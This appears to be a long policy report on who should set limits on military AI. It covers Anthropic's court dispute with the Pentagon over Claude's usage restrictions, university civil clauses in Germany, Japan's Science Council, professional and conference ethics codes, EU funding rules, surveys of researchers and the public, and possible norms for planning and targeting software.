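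The difference in wording helps explain the first disagreement, because a US company with a Top Secret clearance is hard to call an adversary, but any company is legally a person. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington opinion, pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had stopped government users more than once. He added that the dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

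Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she read the law as covering suppliers who sabotage or manipulate a product, and saw its history as concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Under the majority's reading, unlike hers, training a model to refuse some requests could make it a supply chain risk. Every major AI company trains its models this way, so the Pentagon could exclude almost any of them, and researchers who make models safer would be adding to their employer's legal risk.

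The courts also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's argument, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after he rejected the contract term.

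This is good evidence about why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does less to explain the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, or why Michael's memorandum counted hostile press coverage as part of the risk. Lin's explanation fits the wider ban better. She relied on that memorandum, the officials' angry public statements and their continued interest in working with Anthropic. Katsas was considering a narrower measure and gave little weight to the rhetoric.

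Neither ruling decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude on the company's terms. It would only restrict how the government may punish a company for refusing.

In practice, Anthropic can work with civilian agencies but is shut out of defence contracts, a split similar to the one that Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described after the courts' early orders. Lin also struck down Hegseth's order against wider business with military contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that they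 would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Constantin reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. Working around the refusal therefore took the military some time and effort, but there is no public sign that it lost a capability for long.

### Should suppliers or governments set the limits?

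Joel Thayer wrote the only outside brief for the government in Washington. In a statement published by the America First Policy Institute, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court majority in Washington took a similar view and left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance the risks.

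Thayer's argument works well against a company that approves or blocks operations one at a time, but less well against a fixed condition that both sides know before they sign. If an army buys transport aircraft on condition that it will not use them as bombers, it keeps full authority over its operations but has to buy bombers elsewhere. The condition becomes more like a veto if the army depends on one supplier that it cannot replace quickly. The Pentagon evidently could replace Anthropic, at least for most classified work.

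A government can also guard against a sudden shutdown more directly. Constantin describes a presidential memorandum from June 2026 that requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. A company could obey that rule and still sell its model only for certain uses.

Supporters of supplier limits can point out that "lawful" is a flexible standard. The main US rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. If a contract allows any lawful use, the Pentagon therefore controls part of what the contract allows. Congress could fix this by writing limits into law. That would also meet Thayer's objection, because voters elect members of Congress.

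Suppliers' expertise also supports their claim to set limits, but only on some questions. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, not from second-guessing military operations. Anthropic knows more than a general about when Claude makes mistakes, which is a good reason to listen to it on autonomous weapons, but it has no comparable expertise on how far a state should watch its citizens. On surveillance, its claim rests on the ordinary freedom to turn down a sale, which Thayer also accepts.

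A company is free to drop limits it has set, as Google did with its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in a few months of negotiation but refused to drop the last two.

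## What rules have universities, societies and conferences adopted?

Universities, academies, professional societies, conferences and funders set limits on military research, as companies do, and some of their rules have lasted for decades. Some rules depend on who pays for the research, others on its purpose, and a few on how someone might later use it.

The theorist's planning algorithm is a good test of each rule. Suppose she published it without military funding or any military use in mind, and the corps at the river used it anyway.

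### Civil clauses in Germany

A civil clause commits a university to research for civilian and peaceful purposes only. The first took effect at the University of Bremen in 1986, and about 70 German universities and colleges have adopted one, according to an article in the magazine Ossietzky (2024). The presidents of acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, wrote in 2022 that Bremen and Thuringia were the only states with a civil clause in their higher education laws, as quoted in a working paper from the trade union ver.di.

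Whether a civil clause covers the theorist's work depends on its wording. A 2012 critique in the journal Wissenschaftsmanagement describes the clauses as rejecting research that is meant to serve military purposes or that could serve them. Her algorithm was not meant for military use, but it could obviously be used that way. So could a better battery or a weather model, and a university that applied the broader test literally would have to give up most of its engineering research. The university normally has to decide which possible uses are serious enough to matter, because a civil clause is usually a promise it makes to itself.

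In July 2024, Bavaria banned civil clauses, which restrict a university's research to civilian uses, though no Bavarian university had one. Freistaat Bayern's *BayHIG*, the state's higher education law, also allows Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. Under the same reform, universities should cooperate with the German armed forces, and must do so if the armed forces ask and the state's science ministry finds that national security requires it.

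A teachers' union and about 200 other plaintiffs challenged the law, and the state's constitutional court partly agreed with them. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the compulsory cooperation is void because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. The court left the general instruction to cooperate in place. It also left the ban on civil clauses in place, but on procedural grounds, because only a university or a faculty could complain that the ban violates universities' right to govern themselves, and none had joined the case. In a joint comment on the bill, Universität Bayern e. V., which represents the state's universities, had broadly accepted the need for a cooperative attitude to the armed forces, which may help explain why no university joined.

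The court read the ban narrowly. In its view, the ban only stops a university from using a civil clause to prevent researchers from offering their own inventions for military use, and does not let the army take other people's results without permission. The court therefore concluded that the ban favours individual researchers' freedom.

### Whose academic freedom?

Supporters of the ban had made a similar argument in the state parliament. According to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024), one speaker argued that a university with a civil clause restricts its own academic freedom because it rules out some lines of research. The speaker cited a 2014 resolution in which the German association of university teachers called such clauses unconstitutional. The article in Ossietzky argues instead that the constitutional freedom of research allows universities to restrict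 themselves voluntarily.

A university that restricts itself is not obviously less free, just as a person who chooses to become a vegetarian is not. The objection that a clause limits freedom is stronger when it concerns individuals. If a university adopts a clause by majority vote, an engineer who wants to help Ukraine shoot down drones may have to drop the project or leave, although she never agreed to the clause.

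Universities already limit what their staff may do on campus. Carnegie Mellon, for example, usually insists on freedom to publish, which keeps most classified projects out of its departments. Few people would say that this violates the rights of a professor who wants to do secret work, since she can do it elsewhere. A university owns its laboratories, signs the research contracts and is responsible for its students, so it has a good claim to decide which contracts to accept, but a much weaker claim to stop a professor from publishing unsponsored work. A rule about contracts is therefore easier to defend than a rule about topics, though it would not affect theorists who work without sponsors.

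Bavaria could have protected individual researchers without a complete ban. For example, it could have guaranteed their right to publish their results and license their inventions to anyone, while letting universities turn down military contracts. The same law's attempt to force universities to work with the army is also hard to reconcile with a concern for academic freedom.

### Japan's three statements

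The Science Council of Japan, the country's national academy, has opposed military research since before any German university adopted a civil clause. Out of remorse for scientists' part in the war, it declared in 1950, a year after it was founded, that Japanese scientists would never do research for military purposes. It renewed the vow in 1967, after the public learned that the US military had given money to the Physical Society of Japan (The Japan Times, 2017).

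The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed both vows, but its requests are milder. It criticises a research programme that the defence ministry started in 2015, but does not tell researchers to refuse the money. It objects that the ministry chooses projects for their likely use in future equipment and has its own officials, not outside experts, supervise them. It asks each university to review the aims, methods and potential applications of proposals that might be used for military research, and asks academic societies to write guidelines for their fields.

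The council had reason to act when it did, because the programme's budget was about to grow. It rose from 600 million yen in the 2016 fiscal year to 11 billion in the next, which began a week after the statement, according to the defence ministry's 2026 call for proposals. The ministry says that outside experts select the projects, its staff do not intervene in the research, and researchers may publish freely.

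Under the 2017 statement, universities should consider a project's potential applications as well as its funding, so it could apply to the theorist. Before she began, a review board might ask her who else could use a general planning algorithm. It is less clear how the board should use her answer. If it approved every project whose researcher answered honestly, the review would change little. Rejecting every project that an army might find useful would also deny the algorithm to hospitals.

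The council can't compel any university to follow its advice. In 2025 universities and similar institutions submitted 123 of the 340 applications to the programme, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025). So there is no general boycott, but the figures don't show how many researchers chose not to apply. Artificial intelligence came first among the 23 research themes in the ministry's draft list for 2026, so the theorist could easily have applied.

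### A council with government auditors

A dispute between the government and the council began in 2020, when Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six scholars whom the council had nominated. The terms they would have served ended in September 2026 without an appointment or an explanation. On 1 October, the government turned the council from a state body into a special public corporation with 229 members, as the Communist Party newspaper Akahata (2026) reported.

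The council's general meeting now chooses its members, so a prime minister can no longer block a nominee. But the prime minister appoints the council's auditors, and a Cabinet Office committee comments on how the council evaluates its own work, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Science Council of Japan Bill*. People from outside the council also advise on the guidelines for selecting members.

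In *Science for Society, Yes, but How?*, Odanaka (2025) calls it a paradox that a reform meant to make the council independent strengthens the government's involvement. He explains that many foreign academies are funded by endowments and donations, whereas the council will depend largely on public funds. The expert panel that prepared the reform concluded that the government therefore had to take part in running it. Odanaka is an officer of the council and has a stake in the dispute, but the bill's summary confirms the main facts. Six former presidents also deplored the law, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025). Two of them, Juichi Yamagiwa and Takashi Onishi, had sat on the committee that prepared the 2017 statement.

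The law's summary does not mention the council's position on military research. The council's new president, Kazuto Kato, has promised to protect its independence and said that subjects such as AI and security need ethical scrutiny informed by history. In 2017 the council criticised a ministry's programme by name, but it may hesitate to do that again because it needs a subsidy from the same government.

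### Professional codes

Codes of professional ethics apply to members wherever they work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tells its members to avoid harm in its 2018 code, the best known in computing. The code's examples of harm include "unjustified physical or mental injury". The word "unjustified" permits some work on weapons, since a member who thinks a defensive war is just can help to fight it without breaking the code. The IEEE, a large society of engineers, requires its members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, but does not specify whether the public includes people in an enemy country.

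Neither code mentions military work, so the contractor who builds the corps's planning tool and a colleague who refuses to help her could both cite the ACM code to justify their choices. For the theorist, the most relevant passage is on unintended harm, which the ACM expects those responsible to undo or mitigate as far as possible. She can't withdraw a published algorithm, but she could warn users about its known weaknesses.

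Both societies can expel members who break their codes. This is a mild threat to most programmers because, unlike doctors, who need a licence, they can work without membership. A breach would also be hard to prove if the code does not clearly forbid the member's work.

### Conferences and their sponsors

The NeurIPS code of ethics is more specific. It excludes research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and asks authors to consider foreseeable uses that could injure or kill people. Unlike the professional societies, the conference organisers can act before anyone is harmed. If a reviewer raises an ethical concern, they can ask ethics reviewers for an opinion and reject the paper.

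The rule is also narrow. The theorist's primary goal was to solve planning problems quickly, so her paper would pass. A paper on software that drafts battle plans might pass too, because its authors could truthfully say their goal was to save staff time. A paper on a program that matches weapons to targets is closer to what the rule forbids, but its authors could still argue that they want fewer mistakes rather than more deaths. A rejected author can also post the paper online, where any army can read it.

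The rule covers only papers, so it does not stop an arms company from sponsoring the conference. A ban on such sponsors would be easy to enforce because sponsors advertise their names, but organisers would have to define "arms company". Palantir and Google both supply the Pentagon, but neither mainly makes weapons. A ban would deny the excluded companies some prestige and contact with students, but it would not affect what anyone publishes.

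Some researchers want conferences to discuss the subject before they write more rules. The organisers of the AI for Peace workshop, held at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, argued that the main conferences had no formal place for researchers to debate the military use of their work. They invited papers on subjects such as whistleblowing, disarmament and audits of existing military systems. They excluded papers that promote or optimise military AI, and defence research without a critical, ethical or governance perspective. That probably rules out purely technical papers on making a targeting program less likely to hit civilians, which some people who favour working with the military consider the most valuable kind of work.

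These exclusions applied only to the workshop, not to the rest of ICLR. The organisers have since taken the idea further, and *AI for Peace*, by Garcia, Impett and colleagues, lists a workshop at NeurIPS 2026 with a similar aim. Alexandra Volokhova, who co-wrote the paper on implicated scientists, is among the organisers.

### European research money

Funders have the strongest means of enforcement because they can withhold the grant. Projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, must focus exclusively on civil applications. This condition applies to the project's aim, so if the theorist won a grant to find a better way to schedule parcel deliveries and published the algorithm, the rule would not prevent an army from using it.

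The European Commission is trying to relax the condition. In January 2024 it published a white paper on support for dual-use research that included the option of dropping the exclusive civil focus from parts of the next programme. In July 2025 it proposed opening that programme, due to start in 2028, to dual-use projects. The theorist could still do the same research, but she might face more competition from applicants who promise military benefits, and might start to promise some herself. Researchers who apply to the Pentagon already have an incentive to do this.

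| Rule | What it depends on | Does it cover the theorist's algorithm? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German civil clauses | Purpose, in some readings possible use | Only if possible use counts | The university that adopted it |
| Japan's 2017 statement | Funding, aims, potential applications | Perhaps, if her university reviews it | Universities, if they choose |
| ACM and IEEE codes | Harm and public welfare | Only as a duty to consider harm | The societies, by expelling members |
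| NeurIPS code | The paper's primary goal | No | The organisers, by rejecting papers |
| Horizon Europe | The project's aim | No | The EU, by withholding money |

The most strongly enforced rules do not cover the algorithm because they depend on the aims of the research, which officials and organisers can check in a proposal or paper. A rule based on possible uses would cover it, but would also cover much of computer science.

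### The quantum scientists' manifesto

Physicists who work on quantum technology face the same difficulty. Their sensors and clocks could help doctors as well as drones, and their encryption could protect banks or armies. At a workshop in Benasque, Spain, in the summer of 2025, some of them found that they shared a concern about military influence on their field. They published a manifesto on 13 January 2026. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026) set out four goals:

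- to reject, as a group, the use of their research for military purposes
- to open a debate about the ethics of military quantum research
- to create a forum where concerned scientists can work together
- to press for a public database of all research projects at public universities that military or defence agencies fund

Only the database requires institutions to do anything. The signatories also oppose all military funding for research, but they invite colleagues who accept it to join the debate, and acknowledge that some have few other sources of money. Their approach is gentler than the KAIST boycott, which threatened to cut off a whole university.

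The signatories argue mainly that universities should stay out of military work because the decision to take it on is hard to reverse. A university that comes to rely on defence money would have to rebuild its finances to give it up. The signatories also doubt that a country's present government is a good guide to how its army will use a technology in twenty years, and point to the rise of far-right parties in Europe. Both arguments apply equally to planning software.

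A database would not list the theorist's algorithm, since no military agency paid for it. It might also miss cases that worry the signatories, who cite Leonardo, an Italian arms company that takes part in dual-use projects at public universities. Leonardo is partly state-owned but is not a defence agency, so the database would need a broader definition of military funding to include it. Even so, a database would let students find out who funds a laboratory before joining it. It would also be less of a burden than a ban and would not restrict anyone's research.

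About fifty people had signed the manifesto when it first appeared, and the number doubled within a day, according to the International Peace Bureau's *Quantum Scientists Publish Manifesto Against the Militarization of Research*. *Quantum scientists release ‘manifesto’ opposing the militarization of quantum research* (Banks, 2026) reported more than 250 signatures a month later. The 1980s pledge against the missile shield attracted thousands of signatures, though its organisers drew on larger fields and had more time. Some of the manifesto's signatories chose to remain anonymous after the organisers verified their identities, so public signatures may understate support.

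Marco Cattaneo, who co-wrote the manifesto, told Physics World that the group was "not naïve" and did not expect to stop military uses completely. But he wants public universities to exclude such work, end classified quantum research and set up committees to review what remains.

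## Could researchers agree on a norm for planning and command software?

The quantum physicists' manifesto had more than 250 signatures after a month, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree with it. AI researchers could adopt a written or customary norm for planning and command software only if enough of them already agree or can persuade each other.

### What do AI researchers think?

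For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page of CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies to ask how they felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. Of those who answered, 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

Only 160 people, or 4 percent of those invited, took part in the survey, so the results could be skewed by who chose to reply. If 23 percent of the answers were negative, and people who dislike military work were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 37 percent. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 13 percent. Aiken and colleagues checked for this problem by leaving defence out of some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. That is mildly reassuring,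 but it can't rule out a bias.

Their experiment is more useful for learning which projects people would accept. Each respondent read about one of five invented Pentagon contracts. Software to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief attracted 18 of 21 people, while augmented reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle attracted eight of 19. The difference is large, though the groups are tiny. Among respondents who felt negative about Pentagon projects, 45 percent would be more willing to work on one with an administrative or non-combat use. Planning software is hard to sort this way, since a program that schedules fuel trucks for an attack is arguably both administrative and part of combat.

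Two other surveys asked about several uses of AI. Zhang and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 machine learning researchers. RAND, an American research institute, asked 1,178 software engineers how comfortable they were with military uses of AI. The engineers included graduates of top universities, Silicon Valley staff and employees of defence contractors. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* puts RAND's response rate at 1.1 percent.

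| Use | Machine learning researchers (Zhang and colleagues) | US software engineers (RAND) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills without supervision | 58% strongly opposed | 71% uncomfortable |
| Surveillance | 20% strongly opposed | No figure |
| AI recommends lethal force, a person decides | Not asked | Significant concern, no figure |
| Logistics | 6% strongly opposed | "Overwhelmingly comfortable" |

The columns measure different things, because someone can feel uncomfortable about a project without opposing it. Still, both groups objected far more to killing without supervision than to logistics. The engineers also worried about decision support that recommends lethal force, although CSET does not report how many did. The nearest figure is in ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, which reports that at least 33 percent of the engineers at three large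 software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. None of these surveys seems to have included a question about software that drafts or compares battle plans.

The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, about 4 percent of those invited in the summer of 2024. When asked how governments should change their funding for AI, respondents were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about healthcare and education. Some may simply think hospitals need the money more, so this does not show that they would refuse military work. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a norm, although the question did not mention armies.

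All these answers also predate the war with Iran and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Researchers may have changed their minds since, in either direction.

### Why not count signatures?

Open letters get more attention than surveys, but they don't measure opinion. In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers sent a letter to Jeff Dean during the dispute over military AI, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Nobody asked the colleagues who did not sign for their views, and they may have disagreed, never seen the letter, worried about their jobs, or agreed with only part of it.

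Fewer than 4 percent of Google's staff signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, whereas almost a quarter of the people surveyed by Aiken and colleagues disliked the idea of Pentagon work. These are different groups, but the gap suggests that many people with doubts never sign anything. A letter can also exaggerate agreement, because its signers may want different things from the same text. The number of signatures does show how many people will take a risk for a particular demand, which matters to an employer deciding whether to give in. But a norm also depends on the people who would never write to their employer.

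### Would the public support a norm?

Researchers are more likely to keep to a norm if their friends and neighbours would disapprove of a breach, but most people probably wouldn't disapprove of work on planning software. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

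Two of the uses resemble the corps's software at the river. One identifies potential targets for future air strikes, and the other uses live data to suggest ways to attack during combat. On average, people in every country leaned towards accepting both, though they preferred the one for future strikes. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

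People who believed AI benefits society were much more supportive of its military use. People with hawkish views were also more supportive, but to a lesser extent. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was associated with lower support for the autonomous system, but had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together. A campaign that convinces people that killer robots are wrong may therefore do little to turn them against planning software. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country cannot risk being without such a powerful technology.

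The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have seen more of this software in war. Its questions were also about whether armies should use AI, not whether scientists should help them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, summarises one study whose participants accepted AI for military logistics but not for lethal decisions. The way researchers describe a tool could therefore affect how the public sees it.

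Opinions also depend on what other countries do. In a Gallup poll described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions shifted when people believed that another country was working on them. Among AI professionals who felt positive about Pentagon work, 40 percent told Aiken and colleagues that a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. Committed objectors would probably keep to a norm if the threat from China grew, but many of their colleagues might not.

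### Four norms and one paper

Suppose a professor and two doctoral students invent a planner that lets 40 simulated units divide up tasks and change their plan when the opponent reacts. It wins 70 percent of matches in a commercial strategy game, compared with 55 percent for the best earlier method. A civilian science agency paid for the work, and the team wants to publish the paper and code online. A military use is easy to foresee, since US Army researchers tested COA-GPT's battle plans in a modified version of a similar game.

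The table applies four possible norms to this paper and to AI research more widely.

| Norm | Is it clear? | Could others detect a breach? | Cost to the researcher | Effect on general-purpose models | May the team publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all military work | For contracts, yes | Often, from funding records | High if she relies on defence money | None unless their makers stop selling to armies | Yes |
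| Refuse named uses | As clear as the list | Rarely without an insider | Low for most people | Small, since the same model serves other uses | Yes |
| Contribute only under published conditions | If the conditions are specific | Only if the army reports back | Possible loss of contracts | Restrains customers who obey the terms | Yes, with a licence |
| Disclose military funding and foreseeable use | For funding, yes | Often for funding, rarely for use | Usually low | Makers could list their military customers | Yes, with a statement |

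None of the four would stop the team from publishing, since none forbids a method merely because an army might want it.

A norm against all military work is the easiest to explain. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want researchers to avoid military money where they can. They suggest replacing it with government funds for civilian science, grants from professional societies, trustworthy foundations, companies with an ethical mission, or crowdfunding. A theorist might manage on these sources, but crowdfunding is unlikely to pay for a robotics laboratory. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also start from the belief that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm. Many supporters of defensive wars would agree but still think their country's army needs good software.

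The bigger obstacle is that 38 percent of the professionals surveyed by Aiken and colleagues liked the idea of working for the Pentagon. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* concludes that AI firms also find the Pentagon an attractive customer, and that its contracting rules are among the main obstacles to working with it. Refusing all military work could be a norm for a committed group, as pacifism is, but it is unlikely to become one for the whole field.

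More people could probably agree to refuse specific uses, but whether the norm matters would depend on which uses it names. A list of only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would leave out planning, as Anthropic's limits did. The list would need an entry such as "software that proposes people to attack" to cover any command software.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose defining AI weapons by what they do rather than by a technical label, and want AI researchers to help throughout the process of regulating them. Defining software by its behaviour makes sense for a regulator who can inspect a system in use, but is less helpful to someone writing the code. For example, "software that proposes targets faster than staff can check them" might describe a program in one headquarters but not in another with more staff.

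Outsiders usually learn of a forbidden use through an insider or a journalist. According to Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, investigators found that Microsoft was working closely with an Israeli military unit to store surveillance data about Palestinians, and a campaign by Microsoft workers then helped make the company reduce its ties with the Israeli military. The use was specific enough for staff to recognise it and object.

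The team with the planner could publish its paper without violating the norm. If a defence laboratory later asked the students to replace the game's units with artillery batteries and its objectives with people on a target list, they would have to refuse. The norm applies when a researcher adapts a method, at which point she knows much more about its purpose than she did when she invented it.

Under the norm of published conditions, the students could accept that job on public terms. They might require that a person spend at least ten minutes checking each target and that the army publish its error rate every year. These conditions are much clearer than a promise of "responsible use", which few people find persuasive. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, but Aiken and colleagues found that 67 percent of respondents were not at all familiar with them, and over half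 said the principles did not change their willingness to work on Pentagon projects.

Many people accept that a supplier can set conditions. In an American poll from February 2026, 53 percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, and only 29 percent would require them to give the military full access, according to ITIF's *2026 AI Public Opinion Memo* (2026). But if the army classified its error rate, nobody outside could tell whether it was keeping its promise. Suppliers can also lose business by setting conditions, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon over two of them. Two doctoral students have far less bargaining power than Anthropic, so they would need other laboratories to insist on the same terms.

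Disclosure is the least demanding norm. The team would state that a civilian agency paid for the work and that an army could use the planner to coordinate units or assign them to targets. If every planning paper had the same vague sentence about military use, readers would soon skip it. The statement would be better if the team added that the planner had beaten only the game's built-in opponents and might do much worse against an enemy who studied how it played. That could discourage an army from trusting the planner too early, but it could also show the army which problem to solve next.

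A researcher who discloses military funding might lose a prospective student or a foreign collaborator. That is partly the purpose of disclosure, because people can only decide whether to work with her on that basis if they know who pays for the research.

Disclosure has the best chance of general agreement, because researchers can accept it whether or not they think military work is wrong. This is a guess based on answers to related questions, since none of the surveys tested it. Some people in national security also want clearer expectations. In a 2026 Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 practitioners and policymakers, more than a third found the lack of norms for military AI extremely concerning (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*). The four norms are partly compatible, so everyone could disclose, and those who agree on a list of forbidden uses could also refuse them. But disclosure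 alone would not stop any army from using the planner.

### Can a licence keep armies out?

The team could publish its code under a licence that forbids military use. Meta did this with Llama, a family of language models that anyone can download. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes belonging to the Chinese armed forces, nevertheless built a military model on top of Llama to support intelligence work and operational decisions.

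Meta objected that this broke its terms, but it had no way to recall the copies. Outsiders learned of the model because the researchers described it in published papers. A more secretive team could have done the same without anyone noticing.

Days after the report, Meta announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. American agencies would hardly have needed one if they had been ignoring the ban. The licence therefore seems to have restrained the United States but not China, as critics of one-sided restraint would predict. This is only one case, and it is unclear whether any Chinese commander ever used the model. The exception also shows that the ban was not a lasting norm, since Meta could change it without asking the researchers who had built Llama or those who built on it.

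Suppliers have more control when a model stays on their own computers, because they can close a customer's account. But most of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that advanced models should be open source. Two thirds also thought creators should be responsible for the effects of their systems, so at least one in six must have held both views. These views may be hard to combine, because a creator who lets everyone download a model gives up most of her influence over its use. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source", a term people use loosely. Under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, a licence that bans military use is not open source, because it may not exclude any field of activity.

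A licence would achieve even less for the planner than it did for Llama. Training a large language model from scratch is very expensive, so a free copy is valuable. But a competent programmer can write a new version of the planner from the team's paper, and a copyright licence on the original code does not cover the idea behind it.

### Why biological weapons were easier

Hardly any biologists would openly help make a biological weapon, and opponents of military AI would like a similar norm. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons lacks formal verification, so the biologists' norm needs other support.

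That support exists partly because people can recognise a biological weapon. The treaty lets laboratories work with dangerous germs, but not in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vial of anthrax may help to test a vaccine, but a bomb full of it has no peaceful use. Because biologists can tell the difference, they know what to condemn and what to report. The treaty gives their disapproval legal backing, and that disapproval makes it harder for a government to recruit staff for a weapons programme and keep them quiet.

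The ban also required fairly little of the United States, which had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that they would mainly help poorer states that could not afford anything else, and that a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them, but few generals would say that their country hardly needs planning software.

Even with these advantages, the norm against biological weapons failed in the Soviet Union, where the government signed the treaty and then secretly employed thousands of people to work on them. A professional norm does little to stop such work when the state hides it and punishes anyone who talks about it.

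No comparable treaty covers planning software. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They have paid increasing attention to military AI more broadly only since 2023, at the United Nations and a series of summits. Planning software also carries little stigma. The surveys suggest there is stigma around machines that kill without supervision, and perhaps to some extent around software that recommends killing, but not around logistics.

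The lack of a recognisable product may be the hardest problem to fix, because a treaty or a stigma has to apply to something identifiable. Any amount of planning software can have a peaceful explanation.

Some outputs are easier to recognise than the programs that produce them. A list that scores named people as candidates for attack, like a bomb filled with anthrax, has almost no peaceful use. Researchers could agree not to build software that produces such lists, even if they disagreed about software for scheduling fuel or planning river crossings. Outsiders may still argue about what a system does, as they have over Lavender, which the Israeli military calls a database. The engineers who connect the scores to a targeting system are in a better position to know.
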